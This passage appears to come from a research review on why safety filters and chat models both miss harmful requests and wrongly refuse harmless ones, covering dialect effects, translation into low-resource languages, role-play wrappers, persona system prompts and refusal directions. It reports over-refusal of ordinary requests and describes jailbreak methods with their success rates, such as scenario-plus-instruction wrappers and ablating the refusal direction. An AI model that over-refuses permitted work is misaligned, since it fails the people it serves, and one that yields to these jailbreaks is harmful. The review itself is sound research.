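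Mistakes changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point in every case, whereas Chicano English raised it by 28 points and African American English by 17. Distance from the original prompts did not predict which dialects would raise the rate. Harmless prompts in Jamaican English were slightly further from the originals than those in African American English, yet NSFW-T flagged fewer of them than of the standard English ones. This is good evidence that the filter responded to particular features of the dialects.

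The control supports that conclusion less well for the other two filters. Mistakes matched to Jamaican English cut the share of harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught by 2.8 points, more than half the 4.6-point drop for the dialect itself. For LatentGuard, mistakes raised the false-alarm rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, about as much as most of the dialects did.

Mistakes also made LatentGuard miss 1.4 to 3.6 points more of the harmful prompts, so both of its errors increased in all five comparisons. With mistakes matched to Jamaican English, its d′ fell from 1.45 to about 0.98. The common-cause argument predicts this pattern, although here it came from misspelling rather than a register. A plausible reason is that random mistakes damage both the words that reveal harm and the words that show a prompt is harmless.

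Even when their distances match, the two changes can differ in other ways. A dialect word has its own meanings, while a misspelled word may have none for a filter. The distances were also measured with CLIP, but NSFW-T is built on a different language model, so changes that are the same size in CLIP may differ in size in the filter.

### Retraining on balanced data

Kim and colleagues then tested whether a lack of dialect in the training data causes the errors. They trained new filters of the same type as NSFW-T on their own prompts, keeping the amount of data constant and varying how much of it was in standard English. They put all six versions of each prompt in either the training data or the test data, so they never tested a filter on a rewording of a prompt it was trained on.

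They also tried two remedies for unbalanced data. *Group-balanced sampling* divides the data into 12 groups, one for each combination of variety and label, and draws equally from each during training. GroupDRO does the same and also concentrates on the group the filter currently handles worst. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the false alarm rates for a dialect and for standard English.

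| Training data in standard English | Ordinary training | Group-balanced sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 | Not possible | Not possible |
| 99.5% | 5.24 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| 99% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| One sixth | 0.00 | Not needed | Not needed |

A filter trained without any dialect data flagged many harmless dialect prompts. With 1% of the data in dialect, or about 40 prompts, the difference almost disappeared. At 99.5%, balanced sampling seemed to help and GroupDRO added almost nothing, but results varied so much between training runs that even the benefit of sampling is uncertain.

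This is direct evidence that narrow coverage causes errors, because the researchers changed the coverage and observed the result. It also shows that a filter can over-flag a dialect missing from its training data, even if nobody mislabelled that dialect as harmful. But narrow coverage increased only false alarms. The filters caught nearly the same share of harmful prompts in dialects as in standard English, even when the training data contained no dialect.

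The format of the prompts may explain part of this. In the published examples, harmless prompts are often strings of short phrases, while harmful ones read more like sentences. Rewriting a string of phrases in dialect can make it more like a sentence, and a filter trained only on standard English might then be more likely to classify it as harmful. The near-perfect accuracy of the balanced filters, 99.95% even on the worst group, also suggests that the two sets of prompts were unusually easy to separate. About 40 examples might not be enough for a classifier used on real traffic.

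The researchers also tested two safeguards built into the image generator Stable Diffusion. PromptGuard adds a fixed safety instruction to the text, while Safe Latent Diffusion steers the image as it forms. PromptGuard noticeably changed the images for 20% of harmless prompts in standard English and 40% to 50% in the dialects. Safe Latent Diffusion did so for at most 1% of them in every variety. The researchers count these changes as over-censorship but acknowledge that some may only reflect a different style or a worse picture.

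### Chat models that refuse less in dialect or Swahili

The evidence in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) does not support its claim that dialect works as a "jailbreak" on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Haq and Saldías asked Gemma to complete 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man. In others, the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The sentence to be completed was always in standard English.

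Gemma refused or evaded the task far less often when users wrote in dialect than when they stated an identity. Only 38 of these 1,743 responses were outright refusals, and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded 630 times when users said they were Black, 116 times when they wrote in African American English, and 95 times when they gave the plain instruction in standard English with no stated identity. Compared with the plain instruction, which is the proper control, African American English did not reduce evasions, and stating an identity increased them.

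Singlish drew only 16, which could be an effect of the dialect or of the particular wording, since the researchers used a single instruction for each dialect. A request for the full prompt may show only that Gemma detected that the sentence was incomplete. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, never refused.

The experiment also contained no harmful requests. Haq and Saldías describe the answers to dialect prompts as less sanitised, but one of their examples is an answer that was more informative without being more dangerous: it mentioned a politician's conviction for corruption where other answers referred vaguely to legal trouble. At most, the results for Singlish suggest a threshold shift towards answering. Without harmful requests, the experiment cannot distinguish such a shift from a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

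In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) found a clearer difference between languages. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, in both English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. More than 60% of GPT-5.2's refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and it refused 17.8% of the English sentences about a "Black person".

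The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2's refusals depended on English words rather than on what the sentences meant. The result fits either a loss of refusal triggers or a threshold shift towards answering. It is the opposite of the rise in false refusals expected under the strong common-cause argument.

It is unclear whether all 169 refusals were false. The sentences began with phrases such as "A [group] tends to", which encourage generalisation, and the judge model labelled about 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions as containing stereotypes. Someone who thinks a model should decline to generalise about an ethnic group would count some of these refusals as correct and the missing Swahili refusals as failures. The Swahili prompts were machine-translated, and native speakers found systematic mistakes in them, including in the names of some groups, so a few prompts may have lacked the sensitive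 term.

### Translation as a jailbreak

Researchers have studied harmful requests in other languages for longer. In a 2023 experiment cited by Sabadin and colleagues, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English prompts into languages with little training data, which raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. A 2024 study by Deng and colleagues found that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in well-resourced languages. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that keyword matching can greatly overstate how often translated requests succeed.

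Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, avoided one source of such errors by counting off-target answers separately from refusals and harmful answers. They tested chat models on harmful prompts in English and seven African languages, with native speakers correcting the translations. On average, refusal fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages, but attack success rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Off-target answers accounted for most of the difference, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%.

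Models vary widely around this average. On directly translated requests, the attack success rate for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 2% in English to 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yoruba. The rates for GPT-5.2 were 1%, 0% and 8%. Translation therefore still works as a jailbreak on some models, and works better in languages with less training data.

Some of the prompts also had African names, places and institutions added. These additions raised attack success even in English, from 2% to 17% for Haiku 4.5. Because they changed the content of the requests, the higher rates for this version are not evidence about language alone. Mixing English into prompts in an African language made off-target answers less common but did not generally raise attack success, perhaps because better comprehension of a request can also lead a model to refuse it.

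The same researchers also translated the 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, which completes the four cells. The table combines the results for the harmless requests and the 100 harmful ones. The refusal rate for harmful requests is 100% minus the rates of harmful and off-target answers, and d′ is calculated from the refusal rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in English, Swahili, Yoruba | Harmless requests refused in English, Swahili, Yoruba | d′ in English, Yoruba |
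|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95%, 90%, 64% | 45%, 46%, 33% | 1.77, 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99%, 100%, 79% | 72%, 68%, 59% | 1.74, 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98%, 83%, 20% | 41%, 28%, 15% | 2.28, 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94%, 92%, 85% | 46%, 43%, 32% | 1.66, 1.50 |

All four models refused fewer harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba than in English. All four also became worse at telling the two kinds apart, although the change for Opus 4.8 is too small to mean much with 100 requests in each cell. Haiku 4.5 almost lost the ability. Bold mathematical letters had a similar effect on the small model Tülu. The common-cause argument predicts that false refusals would rise in Yoruba, but they fell.

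False refusals were frequent in both English and African languages, which contrasts with GPT-5.2's result on Swahili sentences about social groups. The model refused none of those sentences but refused 68% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests in Swahili, so its refusals cannot all depend on English words. One possible reason for the difference is that JailbreakBench's harmless requests closely match harmful ones in topic, and translation preserves a topic better than a single sensitive word.

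The high rates are doubtful. Jordan found that Haiku 4.5 refused 9% of the same harmless requests in English, whereas Akinode and colleagues report 41%. The judge Akinode and colleagues used, GPT-4.1, may have labelled cautious or partial answers as refusals. Its labels matched those of native speakers on only 61% of answers to harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 80% in Swahili. Haiku 4.5's refusals fall so much between English and Yoruba that a drop would remain even if many labels were wrong, but the smaller differences in the table may disappear.

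Harmless requests did go unanswered more often in some cases. GPT-4o answered 42% of them in English but only 27% in Yoruba, because its off-target answers rose from 13% to 40%. These came from a failure to understand Yoruba, which has nothing to do with safety training. Counting them as refusals would make over-refusal appear to rise along with jailbreaks, which could be mistaken for evidence of a common cause.

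*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Hausa, a West African language. Before any extra training, the model was scored as refusing all 500 harmful prompts, but it was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless ones. A judge rated 96.2% of the supposed refusals as low quality, and the researchers read the answers and found that the model often failed to engage with the prompt at all.

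### The one-cause argument in content moderation

Sabadin and colleagues give the fullest argument that the two errors share a cause. They distinguish what a message looks like from what it does. A stranger grooming a child and an older sibling planning a surprise present might both tell the child, in identical words, to keep their chats secret from a parent. On this account, a system that judges by words will flag harmless messages that resemble abuse and miss abuse in forms it has not seen.

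Part of their evidence comes from HateCheck, a set of test messages that use the same words in hateful and harmless ways. Four older systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but correctly judged only 18% to 40% of messages in which members of a group used a slur about themselves. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. If so, the errors depend on which words the training data pair with harm, as research on refusal triggers also suggests.

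The best evidence for over-flagging concerns dialects of English, while the best evidence for missed harm concerns languages with few resources. This leaves a gap in the argument, because errors that affect different groups might have different causes. To address it, researchers tested five systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version, which together cover eleven languages. The harmless messages resembled hate, for example because they quoted it to object to it. The harmful messages were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words.

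The table shows the results for three of the languages. The first number in each cell is the share of harmless messages flagged, and the second is the share of hateful messages missed.

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 52.7%, 60.7% | 4.3%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8%, 42.1% | 43.9%, 51.7% | 57.7%, 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3%, 15.0% | 43.4%, 49.7% | 22.7%, 72.1% |
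| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2%, 8.6% | 28.7%, 63.4% | 19.9%, 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7%, 0.7% | 69.0%, 15.9% | 56.7%, 40.0% |

To measure discrimination, they used the *AUC*, which is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen hateful message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Like d′, it does not depend on where the threshold is. If both groups of scores follow normal curves of equal width, the two are related by

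AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A d′ of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, which is chance, and a d′ of 1.6 gives about 0.87.

The toxicity classifier was close to chance in every language, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.64. PolyGuard, a safety classifier trained on 17 languages, scored highest in English at 0.87, but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. The large version of Qwen3Guard was much better than the small one in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic and Hindi. Native speakers scored between 0.70 and 0.99 on a comparable measure, and the systems did reliably worse in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language.

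### Do the two errors fall on the same languages?

The second measure, *coupling*, is the correlation between the two error rates across languages. As in the test proposed earlier for styles, a negative correlation is evidence of a threshold shift and a positive one is evidence of a common cause.

The correlation was −0.91 for the word list and −0.73 for the toxicity classifier. The word list over-flagged in the languages it covered well and missed nearly everything in the others. The toxicity classifier scored typical harmless messages very differently across languages, so one fixed threshold was strict in some and lax in others. Both results favour a threshold shift as the reason languages differ. The small Qwen3Guard showed no clear relationship (−0.23).

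PolyGuard was the only system in the study for which one language came near the top for both errors. It flagged a larger share of harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Without Hindi, the correlation between its two errors across languages was 0.65. This is the best support in this research for the strong common-cause argument.

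The support for this pattern is weak. With Hindi included, the correlation was 0.24, which could easily be chance. Leaving out both Hindi and Arabic gives about 0.52 over nine languages, which could also be chance, so the pattern depends heavily on Arabic. In the researchers' own test, PolyGuard's false alarm rates differed between languages no more than random variation would produce. Arabic's higher rate of false alarms is therefore not well established, although its higher rate of missed hate is.

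The low AUCs are better evidence for the weaker claim that these systems rely on surface cues, but they are not conclusive, because a system could also do badly because it misunderstands Arabic. The hateful and harmless messages were also not matched pairs, and the three safety classifiers were built to judge requests to chatbots, not hateful remarks.

The researchers also have a commercial interest in the argument. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq and are executives there, and Kingston advises it. The company develops systems that detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, including the kind the paper recommends. The researchers disclosed this interest, tested no Tuteliq product, and released their results for each message. Their data show that existing systems fall short, but they did not test whether a system based on behaviour would do better.

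### From classifiers to chat models

The clearest dialect effects come from classifiers. Chat models could differ because they learn from far more text and because their safety training teaches them what to write rather than how to label text. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, provide evidence that chat models share the underlying association. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English versions and asked three models to rate them for 12 traits. The models rated the dialect versions as less polite and more aggressive.

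The differences were larger when a model rated both versions side by side than when it rated each alone. A chat model normally receives only one version of a request, so the smaller differences are the relevant ones. The study also did not measure refusal, and a model could rate a message as rude but still answer it. Gemma's almost equal numbers of evasions in African American and standard English suggest that the association may have little effect on refusals of harmless requests.

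Other research does link false refusals by chat models to informal language, but less directly. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studies requests to rewrite hateful text so that it is no longer hateful. Models refused this harmless task substantially more often in Spanish. Text length did not explain the difference. The paper suggests informal registers or idioms as a cause but does not test them separately from the language.

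*Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, provides a stronger example. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of 50 harmless questions about the dialect, including one about the meaning of an ordinary Iraqi word, but refused none in standard Arabic. No other system in the benchmark refused any. The sample is small and shows only a rise in false refusals. Because it includes no harmful requests, it can't show whether the model is also worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the dialect.

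These refusals seem to have come from a separate safety classifier rather than the chat model. Each contained no generated text, only a notice that the request fell into a restricted category of cybersecurity content, as would be expected from a classifier. If a classifier did refuse them, findings about classifiers can apply to people who use a chat model, even when the model would have answered. Adding Iraqi Arabic to the model's safety training would then not prevent the refusals of these six questions.

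## Role-play and assigned personas

"Role-play" can mean at least three things. For a *fictional scene*, the user asks for a story or dialogue. For an *assigned character*, the prompt tells the model to answer as someone else, such as a ship's captain or a maths teacher. A *user description* tells the model about the person asking, for instance that they are a nurse. Researchers use "persona" for both characters and users, so two studies of personas may have little in common.

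Scenes, characters and descriptions of the user are closer to content than to style, because a scene gives the request a new purpose, a character has goals, and a description of the user suggests what they might do with the answer. Style matters only if the prompt is in an unusual voice or the model has to reply in one. Role-play jailbreaks are therefore a natural case of competing objectives, in which the instruction to play a part conflicts with the training to refuse.

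Haq and Saldías ran one of the few studies that compare what users say about themselves with how they write. The Gemma model they tested refused or evaded the task far more often when users said they were Black than when they wrote in African American English. The users who stated their race also stated their sex and job, so race may not explain the whole difference.

### Matched requests inside a role-play

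*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* is one of the few studies with results for all four cells. The researchers took 920 harmful requests from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a harmless counterpart to each, with the same topic, grammar and output format. They put both versions inside four *wrappers*. Each wrapper gives the model a professional persona, a scenario that contains the request, and instructions about the answer, all in ordinary professional prose.

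The table shows average refusal rates for the 520 AdvBench pairs, with d′ calculated from them.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, plain and wrapped | Harmless requests refused, plain and wrapped | d′, plain and wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9%, 5.9% | 1.9%, 0.34% | 3.2, 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7%, 4.2% | 18.1%, 0.34% | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5%, 5.7% | 1.3%, 0.38% | 4.0, 1.1 |

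A fourth model, Qwen3-14B, refused 99.4% of the plain harmful requests and none of the wrapped ones, but the paper gives no refusal rates for its harmless requests.

All three models in the table refused both harmful and harmless requests less often. Llama and Qwen2.5 also lost most of their ability to tell the two apart. The common-cause argument predicts that loss, but it also predicts more false refusals, and there were fewer. On HarmBench, false refusals rose slightly with a few wrappers, at most from 0.2% to 2.2%.

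Gemma's plain refusal rate is doubtful, and so is the pure threshold shift that its results appear to show. These refusal rates come from matching refusal phrases, but in another part of the study, a judge model classified 98.8% of Gemma's new answers to 257 of the AdvBench requests as refusals. Phrase matching probably missed many of Gemma's refusals, in which case its discrimination fell too. The wrapped d′ values are also rough, because each model refused only seven or eight of 2,080 wrapped harmless prompts.

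A low false refusal rate did not mean the models were helpful. The researchers examined Llama's answers to 258 harmless requests in one wrapper with the persona removed. Llama refused 0.4% of them, but only 14.3% of its answers were useful, and more than half were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The judge also found harmful assistance in 31.4% of the answers. The wrapper seems to have pushed the model towards harmful content even when the request inside it was harmless. Refusing such a prompt might not be a mistake, so the harmless half of this experiment is a less reliable measure of over-refusal than it appears.

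### Which parts of a role-play matter

The researchers also tested every combination of persona, scenario and answer instructions. The table averages the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 across both benchmarks. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

| Text around the harmful request | Refused | Answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
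| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Answer instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and answer instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and answer instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

A persona on its own made little difference. The large effects came from combinations, especially those with both a scenario and answer instructions. The judge marked about 16% of answers as uncertain, so some of the smaller differences may not be real.

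The request had the same wording in every row, so a loss of surface cues can't explain why the models stopped refusing. Competing objectives is a better explanation, because each added part further specifies the model's task. Mismatched generalization remains possible, since the models' safety training may have contained few refusals of long professional briefs.

Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 91.6% of the wrapped AdvBench requests when it wrote out its reasoning first, only slightly fewer than the 97.4% without reasoning.

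### Is the harm still recognised?

To find out what changed inside the models, the researchers compared hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. They subtracted the average harmless state from the average harmful one, first for plain requests and then for wrapped ones. If r is the difference for plain requests and δ is the difference for wrapped requests, their score is

(δ · r) / (r · r)

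A score of 1 means that the wrapped difference is as strong as the plain one in the same direction, and 0 means that none of the difference remains in that direction.

They calculated the score at the words of the request and again at the markers that open the model's reply. In the late layers of three models, AdvBench requests that the models no longer refused scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When a model refused despite the wrapper, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. They call this drop *safety-relay attenuation*. On their account, the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but the distinction has little influence by the time the model begins to answer.

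The first half of that account is uncertain. These models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after a request cannot alter the hidden states at the request. Some of the high first score therefore results from the models' architecture. Harmful and harmless requests also contain different words, so their hidden states would differ even if the model did not represent harmfulness as such.

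The evidence that hidden states at the start of the reply affect refusal is stronger, because the researchers edited those states. Adding back the missing difference raised refusal to as much as 100%, depending on the model and wrapper. However, they tested these edits on the same requests they had used to calculate them. In a stricter test on other requests, they reversed the average effect of adding a scenario to the answer instructions. This reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points in the four models.

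However, reversing the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edits mostly made the models refuse more and did not restore their ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Two other studies link refusal to the character a model adopts. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that pushing two open models towards a compliant persona suppressed refusal late in the network, apparently after the model had computed it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives examples in which Llama 3.3 70B answered harmful questions in an assigned persona but declined when the researchers steered it back towards its default character.

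### System prompts that assign a character

A system prompt can assign a character without being part of an attack. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, studied such prompts using seven open models and three existing jailbreak attacks. They prepared each attack against a model in its default state, then sent the same text to the model under five system prompts, each describing a personality with one dominant trait, such as openness or conscientiousness.

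In the most extreme case, a prompt describing a conscientious person raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58% across 50 harmful requests. The rate rose similarly across all 520 AdvBench requests, from 1.5% to 53.9%. But on two other benchmarks, the attack never succeeded against this model, whichever personality the prompt described.

A personality could also make a model safer. An agreeable personality cut the success rate of a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. Attack success rose in 52 of the 105 comparisons in the main results, fell in 33 and stayed the same in 20.

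Park and colleagues emphasise that at least one personality increased attack success in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. Chance alone would produce a similar count. If all six conditions were equally safe and there were no ties, the default would have the highest rate one time in six, so at least one personality would exceed it in about 17 or 18 combinations. The largest shifts are much too large to be due to chance, but the count of 18 is not evidence that personalities generally make models less safe.

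Without an attack, none of the harmful requests succeeded under any system prompt, so the personalities alone were not jailbreaks. This fits the relay study, where a persona alone had a small effect.

To separate the effect of a personality description's meaning from that of its wording, Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each description and tested them on Llama-2-13B. The five traits kept the same order, with the most successful attacks under openness and the fewest under agreeableness. The trait accounted for about 74% of the variation in attack success between paraphrases.

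For every trait, the paraphrases had a higher average success rate than the original description, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The original agreeable description lowered the rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases raised it to 18.4% on average. The paraphrases only replaced words with close synonyms, so they don't show how a change of register would affect the rate.

The researchers also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as those for a data analyst or a creative writing coach. All 15 raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. Since every prompt raised the rate, adding instructions may matter more than the particular role. Results for Llama-2-13B were mixed, ranging from 4% to 64%, compared with a default of 14%.

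Because the study measured attack success and not false refusals, it can't distinguish a threshold shift from a loss of discrimination.

### False refusals when a prompt names a group

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the main study of personas and false refusals, uses "persona" in yet another sense. The researchers asked 16 open models how a member of one of 15 groups, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, would label a text. The model did not have to play that person, and the prompt did not describe the user.

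In the three tasks, the models refused an average of 1.37% of prompts about whether one sentence follows from another, 5.64% of those about politeness and 14.68% of those about offensiveness. The last figure falls to 5.1% without two old Llama 2 models.

The researchers compared the influences on refusal with two statistical methods. The first ranked the choice of model highest, followed by the task, the group and the wording of the prompt. In the second, a regression, changing the task from sentence logic to offensiveness multiplied the odds of refusal by about 64, and naming a Black person instead of an atheist multiplied them by about 14.

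The group named in the prompt still mattered a lot in some models. The table compares offensiveness prompts that named a group with prompts that only asked for a label.

| Model | Refused when the prompt named a group | Increase from naming a group, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 87.36% | 12.38 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.45% | 14.08 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.27% | 17.27 |
| Gemma2-9B | 13.18% | 13.15 |
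| Gemma2-27B | 3.80% | 3.78 |

Llama2-13B refused about 75% of the offensiveness prompts even when they named no group. Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B almost never refused unless the prompt named a group, so nearly all their refusals depended on naming one. Several of the newest models refused almost nothing in either case.

The results for these last two models suggest that wording had more than the minor influence Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe. When the prompt left the form of the answer open, Qwen1.5-32B refused 51.98% of the time and Gemma2-9B 39.65%. Such prompts made up a third of the total but accounted for almost all of the two models' refusals. Telling the models to reply with just the label nearly eliminated refusals.

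The scoring may have exaggerated the effect of naming a group. The researchers counted any reply that began with certain phrases as a refusal, and their list included "no" followed by a comma or full stop. In the regression, the two wordings with the most refusals asked whether a member of the group *would* classify the text one way or the other, without restricting the reply. A model could reasonably begin its answer with "No". The prompts without a group were not questions of that form, so counting such answers as refusals would make naming a group look more harmful than it was.

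The scoring is unlikely to explain the differences between groups, because every group appeared in the same sentences. Black people had the highest refusal rate, averaging 14.67%, followed by white people at 12.34%. The rates for men and able-bodied people were just over 4%. The high rate for white people suggests that any mention of race can trigger a refusal. Some refusals may have been defensible, since the prompts encouraged the model to generalise about how a whole group thinks.

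*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused between 8% and 10% of 627 demographic profiles in each run of a survey about abortion stigma, while the other models refused none. It refused 75.0% of the profiles whose race was "Other" and 8.1% of those whose race was white. Its refusal messages referred to content, namely abortion, stigma or the involvement of a minor.

### Harmless villains and stories

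Harmless fiction tests more directly whether playing a part makes models too cautious. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Judge models scored how well each performance matched the character's traits. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between flawed but good characters and egoists.

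Villains scored 2.61 when the prompt addressed the model as the character and 2.60 when it asked the model to play the role. Scores depended on the character's morals rather than this framing, which suggests that playing villains conflicts with the aims of safety training. But Yi and colleagues measured the quality of the acting, not refusals. They also found that models often replaced a villain's subtle malice with crude aggression, which is hard to attribute to caution.

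*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests models on designing interactive stories, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as prohibited cybersecurity content, even on repeated attempts. The model also refused vocabulary questions about Iraqi Arabic as cybersecurity content. The paper attributes the refusals to new safety filters. If the filters make the same mistake with both stories and vocabulary questions, they may be responding to something other than fiction or dialect.

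### Different origins

Role-play offers little support for the idea that jailbreaks and over-refusal share a cause in unusual style. The jailbreaks worked mainly through scenarios and instructions that changed the model's task but left the harmful request explicit. The best-documented false refusals occurred when prompts mentioned race or a sensitive topic, often without assigning the model a role. When researchers put harmful and harmless requests into the same role-play, the models they tested either answered more of the harmful requests or refused more of the harmless ones, and usually made fewer errors of the other kind.

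Training could still link the two errors. If a developer responds to these jailbreaks by adding only refusals of harmful role-play to the training data, the model might learn to treat the format itself as a reason to refuse, as happened with WildJailbreak's one-sided data. Claude v1.3 may have shown an early example when it failed to answer a harmless question about a unicorn inside a role-play.

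## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse inside the model

A model that answers a harmful poem may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Refusal rates don't show which happened, so researchers examine the model's hidden states, also called *activations*.

### Directions and probes

Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at every layer, so researchers look for simpler summaries. One is a *direction*, which they often find by a difference of means. They run the model on a set A of harmful prompts and a set B of harmless ones, record the hidden state h(x) of each prompt x at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

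v = (1/|A|) Σ_{x∈A} h(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_{x∈B} h(x)

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of prompts in A and B. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction v would be (2, 0), so a prompt's position along it would depend only on the first number. Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

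A *linear probe* instead learns a weight for each number in the hidden state h:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The output p is the estimated probability that the prompt has some property, such as being harmful. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit labelled examples.

Both methods find correlations, so if the harmful prompts were all shorter than the harmless ones, a direction or probe might reflect length rather than harmfulness. Researchers use *steering* to test whether a direction affects behaviour. They add the direction to the hidden states or remove it while the model runs, and see whether the answers change.

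### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the difference of means to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the resulting direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the hidden states directly.

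The two errors require opposite changes, because too little of one internal signal produces harmful answers and too much produces false refusals. Moving every prompt along the refusal direction acts like shifting a threshold, so the finding supports a common cause less clearly than it first appears to.

Jailbreaks and over-refusal can also share an output path without sharing a cause. Disconnecting a fire alarm's siren prevents both false alarms and real ones, but an alarm set off by toast and an alarm that misses a fire may have different faults. A common cause would have to explain why the refusal signal is too weak for some harmful requests and too strong for some harmless ones.

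### Different directions with similar effects

Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and harmless questions from XSTest. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

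Steering along these directions nevertheless had similar effects. The researchers built a test set in which each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones before steering. After steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal, such as whether it cited safety or said that it didn't understand.

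The share of correct decisions stayed close to 50% in all three models, so no direction made a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The similarity between directions is partly a ceiling effect, because the researchers steered so strongly that the models refused nearly everything. They also say their experiments do not establish that these directions cause refusals in normal use.

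In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue that false refusals have a different internal basis from correct ones. They gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a question about making a poisonous gas. The direction for false refusals varied from task to task, and its average had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for correct refusals. Removing the direction for correct refusals reduced correct refusals more than false ones.

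The steering result is good evidence that a single direction does not fully control false refusals in this model. The cosine is weaker evidence, because the two directions come from refused prompts with different content and would probably differ even if one mechanism produced every refusal. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their probe, which distinguished the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer, probably because the prompts used different words. The experiment varied the task and the content of the text, but not its register.

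### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether the refusal direction represents harm. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. They grouped plain requests that the models handled correctly into one cluster of refused harmful requests and one of answered harmless requests. They then checked which cluster was closer to the requests the models handled incorrectly.

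| Type of error | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
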